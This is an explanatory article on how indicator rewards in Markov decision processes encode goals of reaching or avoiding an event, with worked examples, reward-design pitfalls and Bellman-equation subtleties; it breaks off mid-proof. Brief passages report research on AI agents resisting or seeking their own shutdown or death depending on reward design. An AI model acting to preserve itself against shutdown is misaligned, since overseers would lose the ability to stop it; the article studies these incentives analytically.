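# Indicator rewards for reaching or avoiding an event in Markov decision processes

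## What does it mean to tell an agent to reach or to avoid an event?

An indicator reward depends on a test that returns 1 if some event has happened and 0 if it has not. A designer can use such a reward to tell an agent either to bring the event about or to prevent it. Both instructions are common in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. A warehouse robot might gain a point for arriving at its charging dock and lose one for falling down the stairs. Practical requirements often combine the two. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that must never hit an obstacle and must eventually reach every one of its targets.

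Researchers in formal verification, the part of computer science that tries to prove what a system will or will not do, study the same two instructions. Like reinforcement learning researchers, they use Markov decision processes. But they usually start from a known model of the environment and compute the best behaviour from it, whereas a reinforcement learner has to discover how the environment responds.

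### States, actions and policies

A Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, a list of transition probabilities, which give the chance of landing in each possible next state. At each time step, the agent sees the current state and picks an action, and the process moves at random to a next state according to these probabilities. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A trajectory is the record of one whole run (state, action, state, action, and so on without end).

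A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, a doctoral thesis on the safety and fairness of autonomous systems, defines it as a map from each state to a probability distribution over actions. Arming, Bartocci and colleagues (2018), in *Parameter-Independent Strategies for pMDPs via POMDPs*, use a wider definition, in which the distribution may depend on everything that has happened so far. Without a policy, the probability of a trajectory is undefined, because the model doesn't specify how actions are chosen. With a fixed policy, the probability of any finite stretch of a trajectory is the product of the action probabilities and transition probabilities along it. So "the probability of the event" always means its probability under a particular policy.

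To give the agent something to aim at, the designer attaches a number, the reward, to what happens at each step. The return is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, usually with a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

For example, r₃ is the reward at step 3. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 at that step adds 0.729 to the return. If γ is 1, a reward counts the same whenever it arrives, but the return can grow without limit when the agent collects a reward at every step. Any γ below 1 prevents that as long as the rewards are bounded, but it also makes early rewards count for more than late ones.

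The return varies randomly from run to run, so policies are usually judged by its average. The value of a policy at a state is the expected return of an agent that starts there and follows the policy. The optimal value is the highest value any policy can achieve from that state.

### A problem with one decision

Suppose an agent in a start state has two actions, "gamble" and "corridor". The gamble takes one step. It leads to the event state with probability 0.2 and otherwise to a safe state that the agent can never leave. The corridor is a row of 19 cells that leads to the event state with certainty at step 20. There are 22 states in total, and the agent has a choice only in the start state.

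Nothing so far makes the event state good or bad. It could be the charging dock or the foot of the stairs.

### Events, hitting times and absorbing states

An event is anything that either happens or does not happen along a trajectory. Usually it is entry into some designated set of states, which may have only one member, as in the example. Its indicator function assigns 1 to every trajectory on which the event occurs and 0 to every other. Arming and colleagues define the objective of reaching a state as exactly this function. Because the function has only two values, its average is easy to work out:

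1 × P(event) + 0 × P(no event) = P(event)

Maximising the expected indicator therefore means maximising the probability of the event. This lets a designer use an algorithm that maximises expected reward when the goal concerns whether something happens. The indicator belongs to a whole trajectory, but rewards arrive step by step, so the designer still has to decide when to give the reward, for example once on first entry to the event states or at every step spent in them.

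The hitting time is the first step at which the event occurs, or infinity if it never occurs, so the event occurs exactly when the hitting time is finite. In the corridor, the hitting time is 20. In the gamble, it is either 1 or infinite, so its average is infinite even though the event may occur at the first step. The average hitting time is therefore a poor substitute for the probability of the event.

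An absorbing state, such as the safe state, is one that the agent never leaves after entering it. Analysts often make the event states absorbing too, even if the agent could leave them in the real environment. A proof in *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (2026) shows how this simplifies the probability that a process enters a target set by a deadline without first touching a forbidden set. Written out directly, the event is that the process is in the target at step 0, or is there at step 1 after having been in neither set before, and so on up to the deadline. If both sets are absorbing, the event is simply that the process is in the target at the deadline. The probability stays the same because the altered process moves exactly like the original until it first enters either set, and that first entry determines whether the event occurs.

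The trick works only when nothing after the first entry matters. A robot with other jobs to do after docking needs a model that doesn't end when it docks.

### The highest and the lowest probability

The attainment objective is to maximise the probability of the event over all policies, and the avoidance objective is to minimise it. With π for the policy and τ for the hitting time:

attainment: the maximum over π of P(τ < ∞ under π)

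avoidance: the minimum over π of P(τ < ∞ under π)

The verification literature calls the objective of reaching an event reachability and the objective of avoiding one safety. "Safety" is a technical term here, and the states to avoid may be harmless. *Reachability and safety objectives in Markov decision processes* (2019) states the safety objective as maximizing the probability of staying away from a state. This is equivalent to minimizing the probability of reaching it because, as *Bounds for Synchronizing Markov Decision Processes* (2022) notes, every trajectory either enters a given set or stays outside it forever.

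In the example the comparison takes two lines.

| Action at the start | What follows | Hitting time | Probability of the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | The event state at step 1, or else the safe state for good | 1 or infinite | 0.2 |
| Corridor | The event state at step 20 | 20 | 1 |

An agent with the attainment objective takes the corridor. An agent with the avoidance objective gambles, and the event still happens one time in five. Telling an agent to avoid an event leads it to choose the policy with the smallest risk of that event, so the event can still occur when, as here, every available policy carries some risk.

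An agent could also toss a coin between the two actions, but its probability of the event would then lie between 0.2 and 1, so it would be neither the lowest nor the highest possible. *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2020) relies on the classical result that in any finite Markov decision process, some policy that never randomises and looks only at the current state does as well as any other policy. Since a finite model has finitely many such policies, a best one always exists. (For arbitrary objectives there may be no best policy, as Arming and colleagues point out, only policies that get ever closer to the optimal value.) The highest and lowest probabilities can be computed in time polynomial in the size of the model, and tools such as PRISM and Storm automate the computation.

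*Reachability and safety objectives in Markov decision processes* describes a way to simplify the avoidance calculation. An action that leads to the event state for certain is the worst possible action for an agent that wants to avoid it, so the analyst can delete it. A state that has lost all its actions in this way is as bad as the event state, so the analyst can remove it and redirect every transition into it straight to the event. In the example, the last cell of the corridor has only one action, which leads to the event, so the analyst removes that cell first. The cell before it then leads straight to the event, and the analyst works back in this way through all 19 cells. The corridor action itself now leads to the event for certain, so the analyst deletes it too, leaving only the gamble. The attainment agent would have chosen the corridor action.

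### Events that depend on the past

Some events, such as "the door was opened twice", cannot be identified from the current state alone. If the state records only a robot's position and whether the door is open, then when the door is open, the state does not show whether this is the first opening or the second.

Adding the missing history to the state solves this problem. A memory variable starts at 0, goes up by one each time the door changes from shut to open, and stops at 2. Each new state pairs an old state with the count, so the event is again entry into a set of states, the pairs whose count is 2. Hitting times, absorbing states and both objectives then apply without change. Alur and colleagues describe this as a product construction. The algorithm finds a policy for the pairs, and the agent carries it out in the original environment by keeping the count.

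Reward machines use the same idea. A reward machine is a finite set of memory values with a rule for updating them and a rule for the reward given in each. *Reward Machines* (2020) explains that the rewards may depend on history if the state includes only the environment's state, but depend only on the current step once the state also includes the memory value. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) has a mining task in which the agent must bring ore to a marketplace, for a reward of 1 if it has collected gold and 1.1 if it has collected platinum. Arriving at the marketplace can therefore give two different rewards, and the machine's memory distinguishes the two cases.

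The agent also needs the memory to act well. In a grid task from *Neural Reward Machines* (2024), it has to visit a pickaxe, a patch of lava and a door, in any order. Suppose the pickaxe is to the left of a junction and the door is to the right. A deterministic policy that sees only the agent's current cell always turns the same way at the junction. If the policy also sees a memory of which of the three the agent has visited (eight combinations), it can go left first and right afterwards. The classical result about policies that look only at the current state still holds if the state is the pair of cell and memory.

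Adding memory increases the number of states, so a grid of 100 cells with those eight combinations becomes a problem with up to 800 states. A fixed number of memory values also can't record everything. *Reward Machines* gives the example of counting how often the agent has reached a state, which no reward machine can do in general. A reward machine can track "opened twice" because the counter can stop at 2, but it can't track "opened more often than the window" if the difference between the two counts can grow without limit.

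Some events do not happen at any particular step, such as "the door opens infinitely often". For a broad class of these, the omega-regular properties, Arming and colleagues describe a reduction to reaching a set. The analyst adds suitable memory to the model, then looks for regions of the enlarged model where the agent can stay forever while continuing to satisfy the condition. The highest probability of satisfying the property equals the highest probability of reaching such a region.

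### Why the choice matters to whoever sets the goal

A designer who wants a robot to stay in working order can tell it to reach the charging dock or never to let the battery run flat. These instructions have similar goals but give the agent different problems. Once the robot has docked, the indicator for the first is 1 and nothing the robot does later can change that. The robot can fail the second at any step, and its success isn't settled unless it gets to a state from which the event can no longer happen, like the safe state in the example.

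Both objectives count only whether the event occurs. The attainment agent takes the corridor whether it has 20 cells or 20,000, and would do so even if every step broke something. Alur and colleagues write that users must encode the behaviour they want by hand, as rewards on transitions, which they consider a key shortcoming of reinforcement learning. An indicator reward encodes very little of that behaviour. The omissions can be serious when the event is the agent's own shutdown. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) considers giving an advanced AI the goal of being turned off, because many other goals would give it a reason to prevent shutdown, but has to add that the AI must not blow up the world to achieve this goal.

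## How is an event turned into a reward?

Designers can spread an event's indicator over the steps of a trajectory in several ways. In some environments these are interchangeable, but in others some of them lead the agent to do the opposite of what the designer wanted. Discounting adds further complications, so returns here are plain sums (γ = 1) unless noted otherwise.

### A reward for every visit

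The obvious construction pays 1 at each step the agent spends in the event states. With E for the set of event states:

r(s) = 1 if s is in E, and 0 otherwise

The per-visit reward is 1 each time the agent visits E, the set of states in which the event occurs, and 0 otherwise. If the agent should avoid the event, the designer replaces the 1 with −1. When the reward is 1, the undiscounted return is the number of visits to E, so the agent learns to maximise the expected number of visits, which can be far from the probability of the event.

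Suppose one policy visits E exactly once, for certain, and another visits it ten times with probability 0.2 and otherwise never. The expected numbers of visits are 1 and 0.2 × 10 = 2. An agent that earns 1 per visit therefore chooses the second policy, which is the wrong choice if the goal is to maximize the probability of reaching E. An agent that loses 1 per visit chooses the first, which is wrong if the goal is to minimize that probability, because the second policy avoids E with probability 0.8.

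A per-visit penalty may be the right reward when the designer cares about the number of visits. Ten collisions, for example, can do more damage than one. But an agent that minimises the number of collisions may have a higher chance of having at least one.

Absorbing event states make the problem worse. If the agent can never leave the event state in the running example, it earns 1 per step forever after arriving. The corridor and the gamble then both have infinite expected return, because even a 0.2 chance of an infinite sum has an infinite expectation, so the two actions can no longer be ranked by expected return. A time limit of H steps makes both returns finite, but the ranking then depends on H. The gamble has an expected return of 0.2H and the corridor H − 19, so with a limit of 20 to 23 steps the agent gambles, even though it would reach the event in time by taking the corridor.

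### A reward for the first visit only

The first-visit reward avoids these problems by giving the reward only once. Arming and colleagues make the event state absorbing and give a reward of 1 on the transition that enters it from outside, and 0 on every other transition. Batz, Kaminski and colleagues (2024) get the same effect with an extra state in *J-P*, a paper on expected rewards and the verification of probabilistic programs. They add a sink, which is an absorbing state with reward 0, and redirect every transition out of an event state to it. The event states keep a reward of 1. A trajectory can then pass through E only once, because its next step takes it to the sink permanently.

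With either construction, the expected return of any policy equals the probability of the event under that policy. The proof is short. Let τ be the hitting time and let R_t be the reward for being in the event at step t for the first time. Then R_t is 1 if τ = t and 0 otherwise. A trajectory has at most one hitting time, so at most one of these rewards is 1:

G = R₀ + R₁ + R₂ + … = 1 if τ < ∞, and 0 otherwise

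The return G is therefore 1 if the event occurs and 0 otherwise, so its expectation is the event's probability, E[G] = P(τ < ∞). With a penalty of −1 instead, E[G] = −P(τ < ∞). Because these equations hold for every policy, maximizing the expected return maximizes the event's probability under the reward and minimizes it under the penalty.

Arming and colleagues give a reward for entering the event, so a trajectory that begins inside it would receive nothing, and their proposition excludes such trajectories. Batz and colleagues give the reward for the state itself, including the first state, so they don't need to exclude these trajectories.

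Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros (2009), in *Maximizing the Probability of Attaining a Target Prior to Extinction*, prove the corresponding result for reaching a target before leaving a safe region. They also show how to compute the highest probability by value iteration, which starts with 1 at the target and 0 everywhere else. Each round replaces each state's number with the highest average, over the available actions, of the numbers one step ahead. After n rounds, a state's number is the highest probability of reaching the target within n steps. In the running example, the gamble gives the start state 0.2 after the first round. The number stays at 0.2 until round 20, when the 1 from the end of the corridor reaches the start state. Batz and colleagues warn that value iteration approaches the true probability from below and that, without further work, the analyst can't tell how far below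 it still is. An analyst who stopped after 19 rounds would wrongly recommend the gamble to an agent meant to bring about the event.

If the robot has work to do after the event, the designer can replace the sink with a memory variable that flips from 0 to 1 when the event first occurs, and give the reward on the flip. The proof still holds because the variable flips at most once.

Another option is to change how the rewards combine. *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, 2024) defines the value of reaching a target safely using the largest indicator along the trajectory instead of the sum of the indicators. Without discounting, a successful trajectory scores 1 however often it returns to the target. But most learning algorithms, including the Q-learning that the paper uses for training, add up rewards, so the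 designer still has to supply a reward for each step.

### A reward for every step without the event

For avoidance, a designer can also pay the agent for each step on which the event has not happened:

r(s) = 1 if s is outside E, and 0 otherwise, until the event occurs

If the agent starts outside E, the return is the hitting time, so the agent maximises the average time before the event. Chatterjee and colleagues call this a form of safety problem, in which the aim is to keep the state in the permitted region for as long as possible on average.

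A standard reinforcement learning exercise, in which a cart moves left and right to balance a pole, has a reward of this kind. The run ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees or the cart goes too far to one side. In the widely used version documented in Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole*, every step earns +1, including the last. George Washington University's *Addressing Sparse Rewards* describes an alternative setting with a first-visit penalty, where the reward is 0 on every ordinary step and −1 on the step that ends the run.

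The two settings can rank controllers differently. Suppose that runs last at most 500 steps and that reaching the limit brings no penalty. One controller always drops the pole at step 400. The other drops it at step 10 with probability 0.3 and otherwise lasts all 500 steps. With +1 per step, the first controller ranks higher because it lasts longer on average, scoring 400 against 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 500 = 353. With the single penalty, the second ranks higher because it fails less often, scoring −0.3 on average against −1.

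The difference can be much more damaging when a run can end in success. Training usually proceeds in episodes, which are runs that stop at a terminal state or time limit, after which the environment resets. Suppose a designer wants the agent in the running example to avoid the event, gives a reward of 1 per step until the episode ends, and lets the episode end either at the event or in the safe state. The gamble always takes one step, so it earns 1, while the corridor earns 20. The agent therefore takes the corridor, which always leads to the event.

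The mistake is to end the episode at the safe state. An agent that gets there has avoided the event for good, but it stops receiving reward, just as it would after failure. The fix is to keep giving it reward there. With a time limit of H steps, the gamble then has an expected return of 1 + 0.8(H − 1), which exceeds the corridor's 20 once H is at least 25. With a shorter limit, the agent still takes the corridor.

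### A cost for every step until the target

When the goal is to reach a target, the agent can instead receive a reward of −1 for every step until it arrives. Its return is then −τ, where τ is the hitting time, so maximising the expected return minimises the average hitting time. Chatterjee and colleagues list several names for this problem, including the pursuit problem, the first passage problem and the stochastic shortest path problem. Designers like this reward because it encourages the agent to reach the target quickly. The penalty also affects how a learning agent explores.

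In the running example, the agent's choice again depends on how the safe state is treated. If costs continue to accrue there forever, the gamble has an infinite expected cost, and the agent correctly takes the corridor. If the safe state ends the episode, the gamble costs 1 and the corridor costs 20, so the agent gambles. Four times out of five, the episode then ends without the agent reaching the target.

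The table gives the expected returns when both the event and the safe state end the episode.

| Reward | Designer's aim | Gamble | Corridor | Agent's choice | Probability of the event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 on the first visit | Attain | 0.2 | 1 | Corridor | 1 |
| −1 on the first visit | Avoid | −0.2 | −1 | Gamble | 0.2 |
| +1 per step | Avoid | 1 | 20 | Corridor | 1 |
| −1 per step | Attain | −1 | −20 | Gamble | 0.2 |

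If the cost continues forever after a failure and every policy has some chance of missing the target, every policy has infinite expected cost. Minimizing expected cost then does not favor a policy that succeeds 99 times in 100 over one that succeeds once in 100.

Chatterjee and colleagues consider a bonus at the target as a compromise. With a bonus of B, and with the costs stopping when the episode ends, the expected return is

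B × P(target) − (average length of the episode)

In the example, the gamble is worth 0.2B − 1 and the corridor B − 20, so the agent takes the corridor only if B is more than 23.75. The paper notes that a bonus of 1 leads to a rapid exit. It also says that maximising a related reward, +1 at the target and −1 everywhere else, both raises the probability of success and shortens the time to the target. The example shows that these aims can conflict. Under that reward the gamble is worth −1.6 and the corridor −19, so the agent takes the gamble, which saves 19 steps but lowers the probability of success by 80 percentage points.

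### Adding a constant to every reward

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives the condition under which only the differences between rewards matter. If all trajectories from any given state have the same length, then adding the same constant to every reward leaves the set of best policies unchanged. Endless processes and tasks with a fixed number of steps satisfy this condition.

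The algebra is simple. In a task of exactly H steps, adding c to every reward adds cH to every return. In an endless process with a discount factor γ below 1, it adds c + γc + γ²c + …, which is c/(1 − γ). Either way, every policy gains the same amount. But if an episode can end after a variable number of steps T, the new value of a policy is

old value + c × E[T]

and a policy with longer episodes gains more from a positive c.

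Adding or subtracting even a small constant at every step can change the agent's choice. Suppose the running example uses the first-visit reward of 1, the safe state ends the episode, and 0.05 is subtracted from the reward at every step, perhaps to encourage speed. The expected return of the gamble falls from 0.2 to 0.15 and that of the corridor from 1 to 0, so an agent that is supposed to bring the event about now gambles. Likewise, with a penalty of −1 and an added 0.05 per step, the gamble is worth −0.15 and the corridor 0, so an avoidance agent takes the corridor. In both cases the choice changes when the constant's magnitude exceeds 0.8/19, or about 0.042.

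A constant shift also relates the two pole-balancing rewards. Adding 1 to the sparse reward (0 per step, −1 at the end) gives 1 per step and 0 at the end, which is the default reward except at the final step. The shift changes the agent's objective from minimising the chance of dropping the pole to maximising the average time before dropping it.

Chatterjee and colleagues give a similar example with a target and a forbidden region. The agent earns +1 at the target and −1 in the forbidden region, so it maximises the probability of reaching the target first. If every reward is raised by 1, the agent earns 2 at the target and 1 for every step on the way, so it delays reaching the target for as long as it can. In their second example they lower only the two final rewards, from +1 and −1 to −1 and −3, and conclude that the agent again puts off the end for as long as possible. That is right if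 the agent can put it off forever, but not if every run must end, which the paper assumes in the same subsection for simplicity. In that case the agent collects exactly one final reward whatever it does, so every undiscounted return falls by 2 and the ranking of policies stays the same.

Potential-based shaping, which adds rewards to speed up learning, has a related weakness. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a trajectory of n steps, the discounted sum of these additions is γⁿΦ(s_n) − Φ(s₀), because the intermediate potentials cancel. Φ(s₀) is the same for every policy from a given start, but *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) explains that γⁿΦ(s_n) depends on where the episode ends and can change the best policy. With the first-visit reward and no discounting,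 an attainment agent in the running example switches to the gamble when the potential of the safe state exceeds that of the event by more than 1. Giving all terminal states a potential of 0 prevents this, but the paper does not do so, in order to keep the stronger effect on learning speed.

The constant matters most when nobody has chosen it, as can happen in reward learning, where an algorithm infers a reward function from human judgements about which of two pieces of behaviour is better. If each piece is one step long, adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change the comparison, so the constant can't be inferred from the judgements, as *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* points out. The learned reward may then accidentally make ending the episode attractive or unattractive. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023)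 suggests that researchers may have made a habit of giving all tasks a fixed length partly because they got poor results otherwise. Its remedy is to let each finished episode continue forever in an absorbing state with a reward of 0 and to include these transitions in training, which gives the other rewards a fixed point of comparison.

Software can introduce the same problem. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks for reward learning and imitation learning, reports that many implementations wrongly assign a value of 0 to terminal states. Its test for this fault has three states. The agent can alternate between two of them until time runs out, or move to the third and end the episode early. Every reward is +1 in one version of the test and −1 in the other. An algorithm with a bias towards ending episodes does badly in the +1 version and well in the −1 version, so its bias could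 look like skill if it were tested only on the −1 version.

### When the rewards stop at death

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove how the zero at the end of an episode affects a very general kind of agent. They study AIXI, a mathematical idealisation of an agent that can learn any computable environment, and AIμ, a version that knows the true environment from the start. AIXI's model of the world allows the probabilities of everything the agent might perceive next to add up to less than 1. If they add up to 0.9, Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 0.1 as the probability that the agent dies, meaning that it perceives and does nothing more.

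Their first result shows that leaving death out of the model amounts to giving it a reward of 0, as the zero-reward sink does. If the missing probability in any such environment goes to an absorbing death state whose reward is always 0, every policy keeps the same value, because the death state adds only zeros to the sum. An agent that maximises value therefore behaves identically in the two environments.

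Two theorems about AIμ follow. Both assume that rewards are bounded and that at least one available action has a value other than 0.

- If no reward is negative, AIμ never takes an action that leads to certain immediate death. Such an action has value 0. Some other action has a non-zero value, and with no negative rewards that value must be positive.
- If all rewards are negative, AIμ takes an action that leads to certain immediate death whenever one exists. Its value is 0, and every action that leaves some chance of survival has a value below 0.

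Adding a constant to the rewards in an endless process is sure to leave the agent's best choice unchanged only if the constant also applies after death. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 is in a room that gives a reward of 0.5 per step and has a door to certain death. Staying is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5 and the door is worth 0, so the agent stays. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward in the room, staying is worth −5 and the door is still worth 0, so the agent leaves at once. If the designer also models death as a state and subtracts 1 there, the door is worth −10 and the agent stays.

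The two theorems are less symmetrical than they look. With negative rewards, certain death is the best outcome available. With non-negative rewards, the theorem rules out only certain death. Suppose the agent in the room can also try an action that kills it with probability 0.4 and otherwise gives a reward of 1 per step forever. That action is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, which is more than 5, so the agent takes it. The paper calls such an agent self-preserving, which is fair only for choices where surviving doesn't mean giving up reward.

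Learning introduces a further distortion. An agent gets no evidence from its own death, so it treats every risky step it survives as evidence that the environment is safe. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying, along the course of action it follows, tends to zero even when the true risk does not. It may still believe that actions it has never taken, such as jumping off a cliff, are deadly, because it has observed nothing that would change that belief. Any learner whose data stop when the event occurs would face the same difficulty.

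The paper treats the choice between rewards from 0 to 1 and rewards from −1 to 0 as a way to set the strength of an agent's drive to survive, and tentatively suggests that designers could use it as a safeguard. The result depends on giving the end of experience a value of 0. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, argue that it is just as natural to read the missing probability as total ignorance about what comes next. They let the designer assign a utility to every possible history, including histories that break off, so the designer has to choose the value of an early end. The standard value function is a special case of this approach.

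### Does a negative reward mark an event as one to avoid?

*Anti-Goal Reasoning* (Xu, 2026) argues that the sign of a reward does not by itself distinguish events the agent seeks from events it avoids. A reinforcement learning agent takes the action with the highest expected return, even if the expected returns of all its actions are negative.

The running example shows this. With a penalty of −1 for the event, the gamble has a value of −0.2 and the corridor −1, so the agent gambles. If the designer instead gives a reward of 1 for ending in the safe state and nothing for the event, the values are 0.8 and 0. The agent still gambles to avoid the event, although no reward is negative. In Martin and colleagues' theorems, however, the sign matters, but only because the agent compares everything else with death, which has a fixed value of 0.

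Xu writes about Non-Axiomatic Logic, a system for reasoning with limited knowledge and computing resources. Its users have often written "avoid hurt" as the goal "not hurt", which Xu shows can go wrong. Suppose a system has learned that pressing a button is usually followed by no hurt (with a frequency of 0.9), but that pressing it while a light is on is often followed by hurt (0.7). Given the goal "not hurt", the system searches for actions that lead to no hurt and finds pressing the button. Since 0.9 is more than 0.7, it may press the button even when the light is on.

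The proposed solution uses a separate kind of statement, the anti-goal, for events to avoid. Whatever leads to an anti-goal becomes an anti-goal too, so the system refrains from pressing when the light is on. To count an action as preventing an event, the system needs evidence that the event follows without the action and doesn't follow with it. Xu tests the idea on four tiny tasks, in which the system must press to get food, refrain to avoid hurt, press to prevent hurt, or refrain so that food still comes. The system acts correctly in all four. Xu built the tasks to match the theory's four cases, so the results show little more than that the rules work as intended.

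A reinforcement learning agent would not make the original mistake. If hurt only follows pressing, a first-visit penalty gives pressing under the light a value of −0.7 and refraining a value of 0, so the agent refrains. It chooses the action with the lower probability of hurt, rather than checking whether pressing is usually followed by the absence of hurt. Comparing the two actions already includes the contrast that Xu adds by hand.

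The remaining disagreement is about doing nothing, which Xu's system does unless it has enough reason to act. In a Markov decision process, doing nothing is an action with its own consequences, and the designer has to include it. The start state of the running example has no such action, so the agent must choose between two risks. If the designer added a "wait" action that kept the agent at the start forever, an agent with the first-visit penalty would choose it, for a return of 0. But waiting is not safe in Xu's third task, where hurt follows the light unless the system presses. A penalised agent would press there, because pressing returns 0 and waiting returns −1.

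## How are the best attainment value and the best avoidance value related?

The best probability of bringing an event about and the best probability of preventing it usually add up to more than 1, because they come from different policies. Under any single policy, the probability that the event happens and the probability that it doesn't add up to 1.

### The sum of the two best values

With an undiscounted first-visit reward of +1, the expected return of a policy π is P(π), the probability of the event under π. The best attainment value is therefore

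max over π of P(π)

With a penalty of −1, the expected return is −P(π), so the best avoidance value is

max over π of −P(π) = −(min over π of P(π))

The two values sum to the probability gap, max P − min P, which is never negative. The gap is zero only if every policy gives the event the same probability, and it is 1 if one policy makes the event certain and another makes it impossible.

In the running example, the attainment value is 1 (the corridor), the avoidance value is −0.2 (the gamble) and the gap is 0.8. One step later the agent has no choices left, so the gap is 0 whichever state it has reached, including the corridor, where the event is certain, and the safe state, where it is impossible. The gap therefore measures the agent's influence over the event rather than how likely the event is.

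A designer can also give the avoidance agent +1 if the event never occurs. The expected return of π is then 1 − P(π), and the best avoidance value is 1 − min P, or 0.8 in the example. The sum of the best attainment and avoidance values is then 1 plus the gap. In the example, this sum is 1.8.

That total is possible because reaching and avoiding the event are complements only under one fixed policy. Cano Córdoba defines the probability that a policy avoids the event as 1 minus the probability that the same policy reaches it.

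| Policy | Probability of reaching the event | Probability of avoiding it | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Gamble | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Best policy for each column | 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 |

The identities that do hold between optimal values pair a maximum with a minimum:

max P(avoid) = 1 − min P(reach)

min P(avoid) = 1 − max P(reach)

Two agents can achieve 1 and 0.8 only if each acts alone in the environment. *Reachability and safety objectives in Markov decision processes* discusses games in which two players share an environment, and one tries to reach a state while the other tries to prevent this. Their strategies together determine a single probability of reaching the state, so their chances of success again add up to 1.

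Cano Córdoba's identities also cover events with a deadline and restricted sets of policies. Restricting the policies can narrow the gap but not widen it, because it removes candidates for both the maximum and the minimum. A deadline can widen or narrow the gap. In the running example, if only the first 10 steps count, the event has probability 0 in the corridor and 0.2 with the gamble. The gap falls to 0.2 and the two agents swap actions, so the attainment agent gambles and the avoidance agent takes the corridor. In a different example, one action brings the event at step 1 and the only alternative brings it at step 5. The gap is then 1 for deadlines of one to four steps, and 0 for longer deadlines or none, because the agent can delay the event but not prevent it.

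### Opposite reward functions

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) compares reward functions by how they rank all policies. Two reward functions are equivalent if they rank the policies in the same order, and opposites if they rank them in reverse order. A reward function is trivial if it gives every policy the same expected return. They use the whole ranking because training rarely finds the best policy in complex environments, so the order of the inferior policies matters too.

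By these definitions, the +1 and −1 first-visit rewards are opposites, since their expected returns are P(π) and −P(π). The −1 first-visit reward and the +1 reward for non-occurrence are equivalent, since their expected returns, −P(π) and 1 − P(π), differ by a constant. All three rewards are trivial exactly when the gap is zero.

The avoidance reward of +1 per step fails when the episode ends at the safe state as well as at the event. An agent that takes the corridor with probability p then has an expected return of 1 + 19p and brings about the event with probability 0.2 + 0.8p. Both rise with p, so this reward is equivalent to the attainment reward.

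The best attainment policy is the worst avoidance policy, but knowing the worst avoidance policy identifies the best one only if there are just two actions to choose from. If the running example had a third action that led to the event with probability 0.1, the attainment agent would still take the corridor, but the avoidance agent would switch from the gamble to the new action, and the gap would grow to 0.9.

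Giving one agent both rewards for the same event achieves little. With a reward of a and a penalty of b on the first visit, the expected return is (a − b)P(π), so the agent pursues the event if a is larger, avoids it if b is larger and has no preference if they are equal. Ranking the objectives by priority doesn't help either. Skalse and Abate note that when all the rewards are trivial, equivalent or opposite, only the highest-priority non-trivial reward matters. Policies that are equally likely to reach the event are also equally likely to avoid it, so the second objective never breaks a tie.

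### Equations with too many solutions

Although the two rewards mirror each other, computing the optimal values takes more care, and the computation can go wrong in different places for the two objectives. Value iteration repeatedly applies the Bellman equation, in which a state's best value is the highest average best value of the next state that any available action can achieve. The optimal values always satisfy this equation, but other values may too.

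Suppose the start state of the running example has the actions "gamble" and "wait", where waiting keeps the agent in the start state. Let v be the highest probability of the event from there. Gambling gives 0.2, and waiting leads back to a state with value v:

v = max(v, 0.2)

Every number from 0.2 to 1 solves this equation. The true value is 0.2, the least solution, because the agent can bring about the event only by gambling.

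Let w be the highest probability of avoiding the event forever. Gambling gives 0.8, and waiting again leads back to the start:

w = max(w, 0.8)

Every number from 0.8 to 1 is a solution. This time the true value is 1, the greatest solution, because an agent that waits forever is certain to avoid the event.

The equations have the same form. The difference comes from trajectories that never reach either the event or the safe state, which count as failures for attainment and as successes for avoidance. The solution v = 0.9 is consistent only because waiting leads to a state whose value is also assumed to be 0.9, but no policy reaches the event with that probability. The solution w = 1 is circular in the same way, but it is correct because waiting forever avoids the event.

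An analyst who tracks the probability of the event needs the least solution of the Bellman equation for both agents. If u is the lowest probability of the event, then u = min(u, 0.2). Every number from 0 to 0.2 solves this equation, and the correct value is the least of them, 0. Batz and colleagues prove more generally that, for non-negative rewards, the highest and the lowest expected reward are both least solutions of their Bellman equations. For probabilities, this is because an event that occurs does so after finitely many steps, so the probability that it occurs within n steps approaches its overall probability from below as n grows.

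Li, Guo and Guo (2023), in *On reachability of Markov decision processes*, give an example of how misleading a wrong solution can be. It has one failure state and two others, and in each of those two the agent can either stay put or fail at once. Under the policy of failing at once, the probability of failure is 1 in both states. These values satisfy the equation for the lowest probability of failure, 1 = min(1, 1), because staying put leads back to a state with value 1. An analyst who used them to check whether changing one action would improve the policy would find no improvement, even though the policy is the worst possible and staying put forever would reduce the probability of failure to 0.

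The same check is reliable for attainment. If a policy's probabilities of reaching the event satisfy the attainment equation, they are at least as high as the equation's least solution, which consists of the highest probabilities any policy can achieve. The policy's probabilities must therefore equal these, so the policy is optimal.

### Actions that preserve the value

Suppose the analyst has the correct values and wants a policy. An action preserves a state's value if the average of the best values one step ahead equals the best value now. Every state has at least one such action, because the Bellman equation takes a maximum (or minimum) over actions.

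For avoidance, any policy that always takes a value-preserving action is optimal. To prove it, let u(s) be the lowest probability of the event from state s, make the event states absorbing, and set u = 1 there. Let S_n be the state after n steps. Since each action preserves the average of u, it never changes:

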